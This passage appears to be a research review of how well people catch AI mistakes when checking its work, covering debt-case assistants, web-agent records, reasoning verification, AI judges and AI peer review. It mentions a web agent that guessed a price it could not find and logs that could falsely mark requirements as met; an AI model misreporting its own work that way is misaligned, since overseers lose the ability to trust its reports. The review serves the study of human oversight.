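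Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was about 92.6% accurate, and students using it were 93.6% accurate. The students did better on six requirements and worse on the one about the amount requested, but Worledge and colleagues did not find the overall advantage statistically significant. They did not report how many defects the assistant caught on its own, so it is unclear whether it would miss more or fewer than students using it.

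Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unassisted students had judged correctly, but the assistant more often corrected a student's mistake. The assistant gave about 106 wrong recommendations, and the students who used it made about 91 errors. If they corrected more than half of the assistant's mistakes, at least 39 of their own errors must have come from overruling it when it was right. Those errors offset most of the benefit of the corrections.

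Students saw a verdict with evidence, a combination that brought no significant gain in the DeepMind fact-checking study. The debt assistant was right far more often than the DeepMind AI was on hard sentences, and its links made each recommendation easy to check. The experiment did not test the quotations without the recommendations, so we can't tell which part helped. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the relevant parts of legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

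The students had up to ten minutes per case, compared with the court's average of four, and a checklist that court staff do not normally use. Both probably helped the unassisted group. Under greater time pressure, the assistant might improve accuracy more but save less time. But court staff have often handled hundreds of cases, and in the fact-checking study the benefit of evidence disappeared among more experienced evaluators. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

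Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would have produced 792 case reviews, but the published results cover 408, with 204 in each condition. The paper does not explain the difference.

### Checking what an agent did on the web

People can judge a debt file almost entirely from its contents, but they may need more than the record to judge an AI agent's work on the web, because the agent may have ignored a better source or assumed something the user never asked for. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check such records. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser and records its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

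In the opening study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated the youth price because it could not find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. Participants also complained that the record was long and repetitive.

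The researchers next tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages people to judge the answer by the process, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

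In the final study, the team compared the existing display with a new one that combined the list with links into the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with each display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong in each condition. The catches and false alarms in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
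| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers wrongly rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after approving a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught the same number of errors with each display. The four-point difference in accuracy comes from two fewer false alarms. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the 95% interval for that effect includes zero.

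The change in confidence is more worrying. With the existing display, people were less confident when they approved a wrong answer than when they approved a right one, so a supervisor could have rechecked the low-confidence approvals. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases.

The design may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the lists by hand to imitate an automatic system's output, and based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement. The display therefore helped people navigate the record but did not give them an independent check of the agent's work.

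### What 12 people can show

A study of 12 people can reveal a problem and suggest a cause. When several participants miss the same invented price, or give the same bad reason for trusting an answer, designers learn something useful even without a precise percentage.

Twelve people are too few for a good estimate of how much a display helps. If the 96 judgments in the final study were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would run from about −13 to +21 percentage points, and for detection alone from about −28 to +28. The 2022 critique experiment found a gain of 18 points in detecting planted flaws, and a gain of that size could easily have gone unnoticed here. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would have needed about 110 judgments of wrong answers per display, or roughly 55 people with this design. The true requirement is probably higher, because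 judgments from the same person are not fully independent.

Other studies of people checking step-by-step work partly support these findings. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or defective without any obvious sign. Participants were often very confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. The study varied the agent's output and did not compare forms of assistance.

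A better display did help in a simpler setting. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Many of the solutions contained a planted error, and participants had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. They scored 73.5% with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the same steps, and were slightly faster with the diagram. Two other interactive formats scored 80.6% and 82.5%.

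Of the controlled experiments, this one is closest to proof checking, although the problems were far easier than research mathematics and no AI pointed out possible mistakes. Everything participants needed was on the screen, so a clearer layout could expose the faulty step. It helps less with web tasks when the error lies in something the agent never looked up.

### Larger errors and wrong advice

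The size of an error also affects whether people catch it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this with 12 university-educated raters who had teaching experience. The raters scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by two to four points, so the experiment tested whether experts could catch errors in the AI's assessment rather than in the videos.

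Experts counted as catching an error if they rated their agreement with the AI's score 1 or 2 out of 5. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which moved a score from one end of the scale to the other. They rejected 10% of the scores that were close to correct. At that false alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 0.7 for the smallest errors to 1.4 for the largest. Only 26 planted errors were usable, so the exact rates depend on a few cases in each group.

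Experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. An expert who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to keep the original rating, though Dong and colleagues present this result as a gap between detecting an error and acting on it. Revising so few ratings protected experts from the AI's bad scores but also limited how much they could gain from its good ones.

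On the scores that the researchers had not changed, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The answer key also favours ratings that agree with the AI, because one researcher settled it after reading the AI's comments. With keys based only on the experts' original ratings, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points.

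The answer key also determines whether the assisted experts did better than the AI. By the researcher's key, the AI's average error was 0.55 points, smaller than the assisted experts' 0.73. By a consensus of the experts' original ratings, the AI's error was 0.85 and the assisted experts' was 0.68. The first key drew on the AI's comments and the second on the experts' own ratings, so neither comparison is fair. (The AI's figures also cover all 120 ratings, while the experts' cover only the 86 that the researchers had left unchanged.)

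In one case, the AI caught an error in an explanation that all 12 experts had accepted. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. One of the experts admitted to not knowing the subject well enough to judge.

An earlier experiment tested whether background information helps people resist wrong advice. Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025), in *Experiment Report*, asked 276 people recruited online, nearly all of them gamers, to find and classify visual defects in video game screenshots. Participants worked with and without GPT-4o's analysis, and with and without background material. This material, which the researchers call "knowledge", consisted of AI-written explanations of possible defects and the game's design documents. The table gives accuracy in percent.

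| Screenshots | No help | Background only | AI only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.3 | 43.8 | 62.7 | 64.4 |
| Subtle defects | 36.6 | 46.5 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Defects that are hard to classify | 36.2 | 46.6 | 65.4 | 72.9 |
| AI missed a defect | 34.8 | 27.4 | 24.6 | 35.7 |
| AI described the scene correctly but named the wrong defect | 37.0 | 25.5 | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| AI got both the scene and the defect wrong | 30.6 | 27.5 | 9.8 | 18.4 |

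The AI's analysis raised accuracy by about 21 points whether or not people had the background material. The material alone made no significant difference overall, though it seems more useful on subtle or ambiguous defects. When the AI had missed a defect, the material brought people with AI help back to the level of those with no help.

When the AI described the scene incorrectly and named the wrong defect, accuracy fell from 30.6% to 9.8%, and background material recovered less than half of the loss. People did better with the AI than without it when its description was right, even if its conclusion was wrong. An accurate description may have helped them as evidence helped some of the fact-checkers.

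These comparisons are less reliable than one might expect from the number of participants, because each condition used a different set of 200 screenshots and some of the differences may come from the screenshots themselves. Everyone also completed the conditions in a predefined order, which mixes the effect of assistance with that of practice. Participants spent about six minutes on 40 screenshots, or nine seconds each. Where Zhang and colleagues had recorded no AI error, people with the AI's help still scored only 68%. They report that the AI alone detected defects with 97.1% accuracy, but it is unclear whether they scored it the same way, since participants could earn half marks for finding one of two defects. If the figures are comparable, people using the AI were far less accurate than the AI alone.

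### Research papers

In peer review, experts evaluate long material, and they have plenty of room for improvement. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little.

AI systems can find many planted errors in papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper, in one case the statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

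The difference between these figures and the human detection rate does not measure the gain from AI assistance, because the human trials used other papers and other errors, and no people took part in Litvak's test. Litvak also made the errors harder to find after the models found nearly all of his first set, so the score of 71 partly reflects his choice of difficulty. An AI judge decided whether a comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

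Litvak also did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it found. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked. The problem grows when systems are combined, because adding another can raise the number of errors found but never lower it. The 11 systems in the main comparison made 3,641 comments, including duplicates, or about 364 per paper, among which a reviewer would have to find roughly nine planted errors.

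Planting several errors in one paper could also affect the results if an obvious error draws attention away from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) placed four errors in each copy of a paper and found only weak signs of this in AI reviewers. They detected an error 4.9 percentage points less often when the worst of the other errors was blatant than when it was merely clear, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −11.8 to +1.2 points.

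The largest randomised study of human reviewers, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), compared two rules on reviewers' use of language models but did not test AI critiques. The researchers worked with ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The stricter rule banned language models. The looser one let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to look for strengths and weaknesses. The researchers randomly moved 1,686 papers to the stricter rule and compared them with 15,191 that stayed under the looser one.

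The rules made almost no difference to the average score (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6) or to the share of papers accepted (27.0% and 26.5%). Reviews were about 7% longer under the looser rule. Kim and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers found. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the strict rule said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported at least one prohibited use. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if reviewers had an AI critic and permission to use it.

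Surveys are more favourable. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI, another large AI conference, with 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers. Respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey measured opinions of the reviews, not whether reading one helps a reviewer find more errors.

An experiment closer to that question is under way at NeurIPS, a third major AI conference. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a participating reviewer to work alone, with a language model and minimal guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The organisers have not published results. The main measure will be the chairs' opinion, which can be misleading. In an earlier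 NeurIPS experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. A direct test would give reviewers papers with known flaws and count how many they found with and without the AI.
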